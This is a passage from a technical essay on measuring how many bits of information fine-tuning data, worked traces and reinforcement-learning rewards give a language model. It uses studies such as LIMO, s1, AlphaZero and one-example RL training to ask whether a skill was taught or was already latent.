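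How much information an adapter stores depends on where its parameters are as well as how many it has. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored about 1.5 times as much when they changed the MLP layers, which process each token separately, as when they changed the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. On a larger model, adapters on the MLP layers stored more than four times as much as those on the attention layers.

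These capacities are lower bounds, since longer training kept raising them by a few percent, and the smallest adapter tested had about 12,000 parameters. The stored size therefore remains the strict limit, but the capacities suggest how much a realistic update can hold. At 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, the 65,000-bit French vocabulary would need an adapter of about 19,000 to 33,000 parameters, although 4,100 parameters at 16 bits each could hold it in principle.

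Pretraining does not increase the number of bits an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a model with random, untrained weights and let it adjust the overall scale of the model's outputs. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained version. Its capacity is similar on both models, but a pretrained model can do far more with a few bits. For example, thirteen numbers can raise a model's score on word problems when it already solves three quarters of them.

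## Checking whether a few dense demonstrations could have taught the procedure outright

A model that solves three quarters of its word problems before fine-tuning clearly has some of the skill already. It is harder to judge a model that starts near zero and succeeds after a handful of long worked answers. In that case, a tester can estimate how many bits it takes to write the procedure down and compare that with the number of bits the demonstrations carried. If the demonstrations carried fewer, they cannot have taught the whole procedure. Otherwise they may have, and the tester needs further evidence.

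### A rule that fits in 150 bytes

Suppose someone invents a checksum that multiplies each digit of a number by a weight from a fixed list, keeps a running total modulo 97, and changes direction whenever the total is even. A Python program for it might fit in 150 bytes, or 1,200 bits.

A trace is a demonstration that writes out every step the procedure takes on one input. If a trace of the checksum has 2,000 tokens that are moderately predictable to the starting model, at 0.8 bits per token, it carries 1,600 bits. So in principle, a single example could teach the whole rule to a model that had never been trained on it.

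Pass/fail rewards teach the rule much more slowly. At a pass rate of 50 percent, each result carries one bit, so teaching the rule takes at least 1,200 episodes. At 1 percent, the average result carries about 0.08 bits, and the minimum rises to about 15,000 episodes. If a model masters the checksum after 300 pass/fail episodes, the rewards did not teach it the rule.

### Why the length of the program is uncertain

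The number of bits in a program depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that sorts a list can be as short as `sorted(x)`, because sorting is built in. In a language without a built-in sort, the programmer has to write out the comparisons and swaps. Andrey Kolmogorov showed that the lengths of the shortest programs for a task in two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, regardless of the task, because a programmer can always write an interpreter for one language in the other. But an interpreter can take many thousands of bits, so this limit is of little use for a rule of 1,200 bits.

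For fine-tuning, the starting model is the natural choice of description language. A tester can give it the text of the program and add up the surprisals of the tokens. A program of 150 bytes has perhaps 50 tokens. If the surprisal averages 4 bits per token, the rule takes 200 bits instead of the 1,200 bits in the raw text, and a trace of 250 tokens could carry it.

Any program the tester finds gives only an upper limit on how many bits the procedure requires, since a shorter one may exist and no general method can find the shortest. This weakens only the conclusion that the demonstrations carried too few bits. If they carried 700 bits and the shortest known program takes 1,200, a program of 700 bits or fewer might still exist. The tester can avoid this problem by drawing the procedure at random. If it is one of 2^1,200 equally likely rules, conveying the choice takes at least 1,200 bits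 on average.

### How much of a trace concerns the rule

The 1,600 bits on the other side of the comparison are uncertain too, because much of a trace's surprisal comes from incidental wording, such as the choice between "Next we add the 7" and "now add 7" for the same step. If the notation is fixed and the procedure is deterministic, the input and the rule determine every step. For someone who knows the input and the notation, all the remaining surprisal then comes from uncertainty about the rule.

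Suppose that 1,300 of the trace's 1,600 bits come from wording and 300 from the steps. Teaching a 1,200-bit rule would then take at least four traces, and probably more, since later traces repeat steps shown in earlier ones. The prequential code length accounts for this repetition.

A trace also shows only the parts of a procedure that its input reaches. A worked addition of 12 and 34 never shows a carry, however detailed the other steps are. Ten such traces can supply thousands of bits and still leave out part of the procedure the model needs.

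Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn the comparison of bits needed with bits per example into a theorem. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the steps written out before an answer.) Their learner starts with a finite list H of candidate rules. It sees worked examples on random inputs and picks any rule that reproduces all their steps and answers. Its rule will give wrong answers on at most a share ε of inputs, except with probability δ, once the number of examples reaches

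m = (log2 |H| + log2(1/δ)) / I.

The numerator is essentially the length of the rule in bits, and I is the information in one example. For each wrong rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs, q is the probability that it produces the same steps and answer as the right rule on a random input. An example carries log2(1/q) bits of information against that wrong rule, and I is the smallest of these values over all such rules.

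For the checksum, let H contain 2^1,200 rules and let δ be 5 percent, which adds about 4 bits to the 1,200. If the learner sees only answers and must err on no more than 1 percent of inputs, an example may carry as little as log2(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits, and the formula gives about 83,000 examples. If the learner also sees traces, and every seriously wrong rule has at most one chance in 2^100 of producing the right trace, 13 examples are enough. Traces that have nothing to do with the answer don't reduce the number of examples needed, while one example is enough if its trace contains the text of the rule.

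Altabaa and colleagues checked the theory on finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and then accept or reject it. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that an example listing the states visited would be worth about 600 examples that gave only the verdict. In simulations the gain was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The gain grew with string length, since longer strings take the machine through more of its states. Most of the information came from the early states in the list.

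The gain can also be modest. In a second test, a rule consisted of eight weights, each −1, 0 or 1, which the machine applied 16 times in a row. There are 3^8 = 6,561 such rules, so specifying one takes under 13 bits. Showing all 16 intermediate results cut the number of examples needed about fivefold, compared with a predicted sixfold. In both tests the learner could check every candidate rule and discard the ones that failed. Gradient descent doesn't search this way, so a network may need many more examples than the formula predicts.

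### Teaching addition to a model that knows nothing

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network of about 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. The network started from random weights, so the skill cannot have been latent. They wrote the training examples in four formats. The plain format is 128+367=495, and the reversed format gives the answer's digits backwards, as 594. A simplified trace also gives the digit and the carry for each column, and a detailed trace spells out every operation.

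| Format | Tokens per example | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | Not reached; just over 85% with 10,000 | – |
| Reversed answer | 15 | More than 4,000 | More than 60,000 |
| Simplified trace | 64 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| Detailed trace | 281 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

Denser examples reduced the number of examples needed but raised the total number of tokens. The detailed trace works with so few examples because it breaks addition into small steps. Adding two digits and a carry has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, so 1,000 three-column sums show each case about 15 times on average.

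Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on 1,000 examples. Ada, the smallest, went from 0 to 99.8 percent on addition with detailed traces. The small number of examples doesn't show that Ada already knew how to add, because the network with random weights also learned addition from 1,000 detailed traces.

The formats also show that having enough bits doesn't guarantee that a network learns the procedure. A sum of two three-digit numbers has at most 1,999 possible values, or 11 bits, so 10,000 plain examples can carry up to 110,000 bits. Writing down the 200 digit cases takes fewer than 900 bits, since each result is one of 20 values, yet the network trained on plain examples stalled. Reversing the answer adds no information, because the digits can be put back in order, but it raised accuracy from 87 percent to 99.97 percent with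 the same number of examples. A network that writes the leading digit first has to work out every carry before it starts, while one that starts from the last digit needs only two digits and one carry at a time.

A format that works well for one model can work badly for another. Davinci, the largest of the three GPT-3 versions, scored 84.8 percent on subtraction when fine-tuned on plain examples, 66 percent on reversed ones and 15.4 percent on simplified traces. Lee and colleagues suspect that it first had to unlearn the ordinary way of writing subtraction. With detailed traces, it scored 99.5 percent.

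The choice of steps also matters. For subtraction, one detailed trace first compared the two numbers and swapped them if the second was larger, while another subtracted column by column and corrected the sign at the end. The small network did much worse with the first trace, mostly because it misjudged which number was larger. Traces helped little with sines and square roots, where a single step may itself require a division or a power. A failure to teach a skill is therefore evidence about the particular demonstrations used, and another set with the same number of bits might succeed.

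### LIMO and s1, recounted

Two results from early 2025 did much to popularize the idea that a few examples only bring out reasoning that is already there. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, and measured a rise from 26.7 to 50 percent. (The two teams' scores for the untrained model differ by ten points, or three problems.)

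Ye and colleagues conclude that such abilities are latent after pretraining, and that the amount of data needed to elicit them depends on what the model knows and how good the examples are, and is not bounded by the task's complexity. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues from the number of examples alone that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights", since 1,000 examples suffice.

Counted in tokens, these datasets are not small. Ye and colleagues cut off training sequences at 16,384 tokens, so their set has at most

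817 × 16,384 ≈ 13.4 million tokens.

Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so picking one takes about 17 bits, and the demonstrations could supply at most about 230 million bits. A realistic figure is far lower. After training, the model's own answers averaged about 5,300 tokens. If the demonstrations were about as long, they total about 4.3 million tokens and supplied about 4.3 million bits at 1 bit per token. For s1, Muennighoff's team deliberately favored problems with long traces. If those traces averaged 4,000 tokens, s1 supplied about 4 million bits at the same rate.

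Those are guesses about length and predictability, and either could be off by a factor of several. Still, 4 million bits would hold more than 3,000 rules the size of the checksum. Even if 95 percent of the bits went into wording, the remaining 200,000 would be about three times the 65,000-bit French vocabulary. Both sets could have held many techniques of competition mathematics, so their having only 817 and 1,000 examples is not evidence that the models already knew those techniques.

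Better evidence comes from other parts of the same papers. Ye and colleagues gave the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters but weaker pretraining in mathematics and code. It scored 10 percent on the AIME, against 57.1 for the newer model. Since the examples were the same, the difference must come from the models' earlier training. The comparison doesn't include the older model's score before fine-tuning, so the 47-point gap is between the models' final scores, not their gains. The newer model also improved on tests far from the training data. It went from 27.3 to 75.4 percent on Chinese-language problems from a Chinese mathematics league, although the training set contained no Chinese problems. On graduate-level science questions it went from 48 to 66.7 percent, using chemistry and physics that the mathematics solutions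 cannot have taught it.

The s1 data support the same conclusion. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the training solutions correct, which Muennighoff and colleagues accepted because they wanted to convey the process of reasoning. A model learning mathematical content from these solutions would have learned a good deal of false content. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, as one would expect if the model had to pick up a habit that takes few bits to specify. Muennighoff and colleagues also got part of their gain without training, by adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop thinking, which raised the score from 50 to 56.7 percent. That is a weak result, since it amounts to two more problems out of 30, but the word takes very few bits to specify.

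The demonstrations, then, probably supplied a way of working, which was to write long solutions and check the work within them. It is less clear how much of this the model lacked. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades of quality, and models trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on the AIME than models trained on the worst. They attribute the gap to quality, but the models trained on the lowest grade wrote answers of 230 tokens on average, and those trained on the highest wrote 5,290. The better demonstrations were probably many times longer, so they supplied more bits as well. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models trained on the middle grade wrote almost as much as those trained on the highest and scored lower. Supplying many bits can also do harm. Fine-tuning the same starting model on 100,000 ordinary mathematics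 solutions lowered its AIME score from 16.5 to 6.5 percent.

### What a good teacher can do with six examples

Both teams chose their examples with care, and learning theory has a measure of how few well-chosen examples can be enough. In the 1990s Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns defined the teaching dimension of a set of rules. Each rule has a smallest number of labelled examples that rules out all the others in the set, and the teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers.

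Suppose the rule is a rectangle on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, and each point is labelled "yes" if it lies inside the rectangle and "no" otherwise. There are about 2^38 possible rectangles, so specifying one takes about 38 bits. A teacher can do it with six points: two opposite corners, labelled "yes", and one point just beyond each of the four sides, labelled "no". No other rectangle fits those labels. A learner given random points would need about 5,600 on average to identify a rectangle half as wide and half as tall as the grid.

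The six yes/no labels conveyed 38 bits because the teacher placed every point where its label would be surprising. The limit of one bit per label holds on average for inputs chosen without regard to the rule. A learner who considers all rectangles equally likely, and doesn't know that a teacher chose the points, gives this combination of labels a probability of 1 in 2^38, so the labels' surprisals add up to exactly 38 bits.

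Labels can also be richer than "yes" or "no", such as a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. Ilia Sucholutsky and Matthias Schonlau showed in 2020 that soft labels can teach more classes than there are examples. Two examples at the ends of a line can teach three classes, for instance, if the left one is labeled 60 percent A and 40 percent B, and the right one 40 percent B and 60 percent C. A learner that averages the two labels, giving the nearer one more weight, answers A near the left end and C near the right end. In the middle, A and C each get 30 percent and B gets 40, so it answers B.

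The extra bits in the labels make it possible to learn the extra class. An ordinary label for three classes carries at most 1.6 bits, but a soft label that gives each class a whole-number percentage has 5,151 possible values, so it can carry up to 12.3 bits.

The same applies when a trainer gives a language model another model's probabilities for every possible next token, as some kinds of distillation do. The surprisal of the one token in the text then undercounts the information supplied, because Bob would also need the other probabilities to repeat the training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 16 bits per probability, they take up to 1.6 million bits at each position. Most of that is predictable or useless, but a tester who wants a firm upper limit has to count whatever Alice would need to send.

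### Tests on the model itself

Since both sides of the comparison are rough, a tester should calibrate it with a procedure that cannot have been in the pretraining data. A random substitution of the 26 letters, for example, takes log2(26!) ≈ 88 bits to specify. The tester can train the starting model on traces of several random procedures to measure how many bits of demonstration it needs per bit of rule. Suppose the model needs 40,000 bits of traces to master an invented 1,200-bit rule, but only 2,000 bits to show the skill being tested, whose program is about as long. The model then probably had most of that skill beforehand. The invented procedures should use the same kinds of step as the real one, or the measured rate will not apply to it.

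Testing a model on inputs longer than any in the demonstrations shows whether it has the general procedure. Lee and colleagues trained their network on sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. When trained on detailed traces of sums with up to three digits, it dropped a digit from each four-digit number and then followed the three-digit procedure, so those demonstrations taught something narrower than addition. A model that succeeds on inputs much longer than those it saw has the general rule, but this alone doesn't show whether it learned the rule from the demonstrations.

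A more direct check is to measure the surprisal of the steps separately from that of the wording. The tester first shows the starting model the notation, with the contents left blank, and then scores only the tokens that state a result, such as the "15" in "8+7+0=15". A model that can add digits may give "15" a probability of 99 percent, so 200 such results carry about 3 bits. For a model that can't add and gives all 20 possible values equal probability, they carry about 860 bits. If the steps carry almost no surprisal, the model could have learned almost nothing about them from the demonstrations, however many bits the rest of the text carried. It may still have learned what order to apply them in.

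Finally, the tester can put a trace in the prompt without changing the weights. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, was given three worked additions with answers of up to five digits. The traces spelled out every rule, including how to calculate the carry. Codex then got 90.5 percent of additions with 19-digit answers right, compared with 9.5 percent for the best other prompt. On multiplication with seven-digit answers it scored 79.7 percent, compared with 5.5 percent, but that prompt relied on Codex already being able to multiply numbers of up to three digits by a single digit.

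If a model succeeds with a trace in its prompt, the trace is enough for that model. To find out whether the model learns the procedure from the trace or is only reminded of it, the tester can put mistakes into the steps. When Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of error in every step of their examples, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so Codex was following the written steps rather than the addition it had met in pretraining. Errors in only a few steps did little damage, since the remaining steps still showed the right rule. A model that keeps answering correctly after consistently wrong demonstrations must have the procedure from somewhere else.

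## Allowing for skills gained by practice

A count of bits measures the information the trainer supplied, but a model can also develop skills through practice. If a run supplied 600 bits and the model ends up with a skill that takes 65,000 bits to write down, the other 64,400 bits did not come from the data. The model may have had them from the start or produced them by practicing during the run.

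Arithmetic illustrates the difference between being told something and working it out. The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. That answer may have a surprisal of ten bits for a model that cannot factor, but it gives no information to a receiver with enough time, because the question already determines it. Bob is such a receiver. He repeats the whole training run on his own computer, so Alice's message can be short even if he needs months of computing to use it.

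Practice cannot produce every skill. A learner cannot work out by thinking that "chien" means "dog", and no model can deduce a random eight-digit code. But good chess moves and mathematical techniques follow from rules, so a learner who has the rules can in principle find them alone.

### Learning a game from its rules

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a separate network was trained for each game, starting from random weights. The network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search uses both to simulate 800 continuations before each move. When the game is over, the rules determine the result, and training brings the network's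 estimates closer to that result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better moves for the network to train on.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

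Bob has the rules of chess and can referee his own games, so Alice does not have to send him any results. With three possible results per game, 44 million results could have carried up to 70 million bits. The outside information is the rules, plus small details such as the typical number of legal moves and a cap on the length of a game. A compact program for the rules might take 4,000 bytes, or 32,000 bits, and this does not grow with the number of games. The training recipe could also have contained knowledge of chess, but Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random exploration.

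A chess player needs a good move in any position that comes up, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number of possible positions at 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. A network with random weights cannot play, but someone who compared the 32,000 bits with the strength of the finished program might conclude that the network already could.

The same limit applies whenever the checker is a fixed program that needs no answer key, such as one that verifies formal proofs. Even a million verdicts from it supply no more outside information than the checker and the list of problems contain. If the checker uses an answer key, the limit is the information in the key.

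### Two million attempts at one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra mathematical pretraining, on one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The answer key's only entry was a wind speed of 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at this problem, and the run lasted nearly 2,000 steps.

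The model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 72.8 percent. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave 73.6 percent. The researchers also ran several controls:

| What the model received | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Sail problem, reward for the answer 12.8 | 72.8% |
| Sail problem, reward for any answer in the right format | 65.4% |
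| No reward, only a training term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |
| Sail problem, reward for a wrong number the model never guessed | 64.4% |
| Sail problem, reward for the wrong answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |

The runs with wrong answers report the best score at any point in training, and by that measure the original run reached 74.8 percent.

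Before training, the model answered 12.8 in 6.3 percent of attempts, so that answer carried log2(1/0.063) ≈ 4 bits. When Wang and colleagues replaced 12.8 with 12.7, which the model already gave 57.8 percent of the time, the answer carried 0.8 bits and the score was almost the same, at 73.4 percent. Choosing this problem out of 1,209 adds about 10 bits, and choosing the best of perhaps 100 saved versions of the model adds about 7. Once Bob knows the answer, he can mark all of the roughly two million attempts himself, so the marks add no bits, whereas the limit of one bit per episode would have allowed up to two million.

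The timing of the gains also separates the effect of information from that of practice. The model solved its training problem almost every time before step 100, so by then it had all the information in the answer, and the later rise in its test scores must have come from something else. When the model trained on a geometry problem instead of the sail problem, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of the total gain of 18.1.

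Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the starting model, because one example provides almost no additional knowledge. That argument is insufficient, because the model made two million attempts during training and could have gained skill by practice, as AlphaZero did. Their controls are better evidence. Rewarding the format alone, which gives no information about the right answer, produced four fifths of the gain. The starting model often failed to put its answer in the required box, or repeated itself until it ran out of space. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 73.4 percent before this training and 74.6 percent after it. A larger model with 7 billion parameters scored 75.4 percent with the sail problem and a solution in its prompt, and 79.2 percent after training on the problem.

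Most of the gain was therefore elicited, though the controls don't rule out that about seven points came from practice. The result also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the extra mathematical pretraining, rose from 3.2 to 43.6 percent with the sail problem, compared with 57.2 percent with 1,209 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 40.8 to 45.8 percent.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially designed problem worked better than natural ones. A designer who combines several subjects in one problem gives the model information through the problem's text, so the bit count should include the surprisal of the problem as well as the answer.

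### Few bits, aimed at the task

Reinforcement learning may work so well on language models because its few bits concern success at the task rather than wording, and because a pretrained model needs only a small change, as the 13-number updates suggest. If so, it should fail when the model needs a large change, such as learning a language from scratch. Developers can reduce the change needed by first training the model on text that resembles the task, which also makes the model succeed more often when reinforcement learning begins.

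The method works poorly when the pass rate is low. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and each step uses 1,024 attempts, it will succeed about once every thousand steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from the other steps under GRPO, which compares each attempt only with the others in its group, all of which have failed. The hardest problems, from which the model has the most to learn, therefore contribute nothing to training.

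Self-play avoids this trap even when the learner starts from scratch. AlphaZero's opponent was always as strong as AlphaZero, so it never faced a long run of certain defeats. A model therefore needs to start close to the task when it learns from a fixed set of hard problems, but not in reinforcement learning generally. A trainer can imitate self-play by ordering problems from easy to hard. If practice on easy problems raises the pass rate on a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model starts to learn from rewards on the harder problem, although nobody has supplied its solution.

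### Whether practice takes a model beyond its reach

Researchers disagree about how often language models gain anything new through practice. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that the starting model could not.

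Pass@k can be converted to bits. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, identifying the successful attempt takes 8 bits. Yue and colleagues' results mean that many gains from reinforcement learning were about this size. AlphaZero's gain was much larger. If a strong game lasts 40 moves and each position offers about 30 legal moves, a player who moves at random reproduces that game with probability 1/30^40, or about 196 bits, so no feasible number of attempts would have found it.

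The measure becomes meaningless if k is unlimited, because random typing would eventually produce any solution. Guessing can distort it even at 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses per problem would find the right answer to 23 percent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the starting model rarely solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. They also found that the trained model's solutions had low surprisal under the starting model, though they checked this on only two problems.

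*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale, for 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so each solution was at most about 6 bits away. Most were closer, since a single attempt succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

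In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the starting model write answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain with no other replacements.

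The opening word is strong evidence of eliciting, since naming one token takes at most about 17 bits. The 4 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per answer. The starting model did not rank any of these first, which means it gave each a probability of at most one half, or a surprisal of at least 1 bit. The starting model therefore received at least about 250 bits of help per answer, far more than the 8 bits needed to pick one attempt out of 256.

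Cai and colleagues argue that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve if it gets past groups of attempts that all fail. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 problems that it solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to those problems and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. There were 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem 256 times, and the new training turned 226 of them into successes.

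Chance explains some of those successes. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail to solve it in 37 percent of rounds of 256 attempts, so a second round from the unchanged model would also have produced new solutions. Another 38 cases went from solved to unsolved. Guessing matters too, because four of the ten AIME scores for the starting models were below the 23 percent that blind guessing would give.

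Even if the gain is real, the teacher's solutions can explain it. Sixty solutions of 1,000 tokens each, at 1 bit per token, would supply 60,000 bits from outside the model. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve, while training with rewards did not. The results for GRPO alone varied between models. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent.

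The best evidence for skills gained through practice alone comes from tasks built out of smaller steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on and built expressions with shapes they had not seen in training. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, some of which stayed difficult.

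*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress on programming puzzles for a long time and then improved abruptly. It concludes that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. The abrupt improvement alone does not prove this, because a few rare successes that the starting model could already produce might have triggered it.

*OMEGA* (2025) found a limit to such gains in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised scores on separate skills, for example from 6 to 22 percent on pattern-matching problems. Scores stayed near zero in most tests that required a new solution strategy, and training on two skills did not always help with problems that combined them. The evidence so far suggests that pass/fail training on mathematics mainly elicits skills the model already has, with some real gains in combining them.

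### What to record besides bits

Because practice can supply what the data did not, a tester should record how much practice took place and how far the starting model had to go. For the two runs with the least outside information, the record would look like this:

| | AlphaZero, chess | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sail problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | About 32,000 bits of rules | About 4 bits for the answer, 17 for choices |
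| Episodes | 44 million games | About 1.9 million attempts |
| Compute | 5,000 processors playing for 9 hours, 64 more for training | At most 5.9 billion generated tokens |
| Starting model | Random moves | 6.3% on the training problem, 36% on MATH500 |

The number of episodes should include any used to prepare the run. Wang and colleagues ranked their problems by first training on all 1,209 for 500 steps, so their single-problem run depends on earlier practice that is missing from its log. Saving versions of the model throughout training also helps show when the score rose. If it jumps within the first 20 steps, as it did when Wang and colleagues only encouraged varied output, the model had little time to practice. Gains that appear after a million attempts could come from practice or from ability the model already had.

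Compute matters because it is part of what an outsider would need to reproduce a skill gained by practice. The outsider would also need a checker and a supply of problems, but not experts to write demonstrations. A low count of outside bits therefore does not show that a dangerous skill is hard to reproduce if a program can check it.

The tester should measure the starting model's pass rate over many attempts per problem, fixing the number in advance and reporting it. They should first remove failures of format, for example by putting a few worked answers in the prompt, and then check the reasoning behind rare successes whenever a guess could be right. Even if a model fails a problem 256 times, its pass rate could still be as high as 3/256, or about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate the solution is less than 7 bits away, and a group of eight attempts would include a success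 about 9 percent of the time, often enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

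## Deciding whether the skill was taught or already there

The EDL from a single fine-tuning run is hard to interpret alone, so Donoway and colleagues compare runs of different sizes. The tester fine-tunes the starting model on one example, then on two, four, eight, sixteen and so on, going back to the same starting model each time. For each run, they divide the EDL by the number of examples n, or by the number of scored tokens if the examples vary in length.

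As the dataset grows, EDL per example falls steadily if fine-tuning elicits a skill, but rises to a peak and then falls if fine-tuning teaches one. Donoway and colleagues add that, relative to the improvement, total EDL is small for an elicited skill and large for a taught one.

EDL per example falls steadily if fine-tuning only has to select which of about a thousand existing abilities the trainer wants. The model absorbs 10 bits from the first example or two and almost nothing afterwards, so EDL per example is about 10/n, which is 1.25 bits with eight examples and 0.1 bits with a hundred.

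### Why the curve rises for a taught skill

Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a coverage model. A skill consists of K separate pieces, such as the words of a vocabulary, and each example shows one piece at random. Once the model has seen a piece, its loss on questions about that piece drops by Δ bits. After n examples, the share of pieces it has not seen is about e^(−n/K).

During the first pass, the model pays Δ extra bits each time it meets a new piece, so it pays KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) in all. The finished model still lacks the unseen pieces, and n fresh questions would therefore cost it nΔe^(−n/K) extra bits. Subtracting one from the other gives

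EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

While n is much smaller than K, EDL per example is about Δ × n/(2K), which grows with n. A learned word saves bits only when it comes up in a new question, which rarely happens when the model has seen only a tenth of the vocabulary. Once the model has seen nearly the whole vocabulary, total EDL levels off at KΔ, and EDL per example falls as KΔ/n.

For the French vocabulary of 5,000 words at 13 bits each, the formula gives these values:

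| Word pairs in training | Share of words seen | Total EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 300 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 2,500 | 39% | 5,900 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 5,000 | 63% | 17,200 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 8,950 | 83% | 34,700 bits | 3.9 bits |
| 20,000 | 98% | 59,000 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 65,000 bits | 1.3 bits |

The peak comes at about 1.79 × K examples. Donoway and colleagues describe it as near complete coverage, but by their formula it comes well before that. A learner needs about K × ln K examples to see every piece, or 42,600 for this vocabulary, and at the peak it still hasn't seen a sixth of the words.

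An elicited skill fits the same model with K = 1, because there is only one thing to learn. The first example shows it, and later examples repeat it. The shape of the curve depends on how many examples it takes to show the whole skill. A new skill usually takes more examples than one the model already had, but a single example can sometimes contain an entire new procedure.

### Teaching a related skill first

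*Bits That Count* tests these signatures on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The falling and rising curves appeared across models and tasks. For elicited skills, a few bits in one example were often enough to bring out a large part of the model's best achievable performance.

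EDL fell to near zero in the control with shuffled labels, but this control cannot show whether fine-tuning elicited the skill or taught it, because shuffling destroys the link between question and answer in both cases.

The reasoning would also be circular if the researchers had called a skill latent because its curve fell. They needed tasks where they knew from other evidence what the model lacked, so they changed what the model knew. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication written with operator symbols, then fine-tuned it on the target task. The target task had previously shown the signature of teaching, but now it showed the signature of eliciting, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

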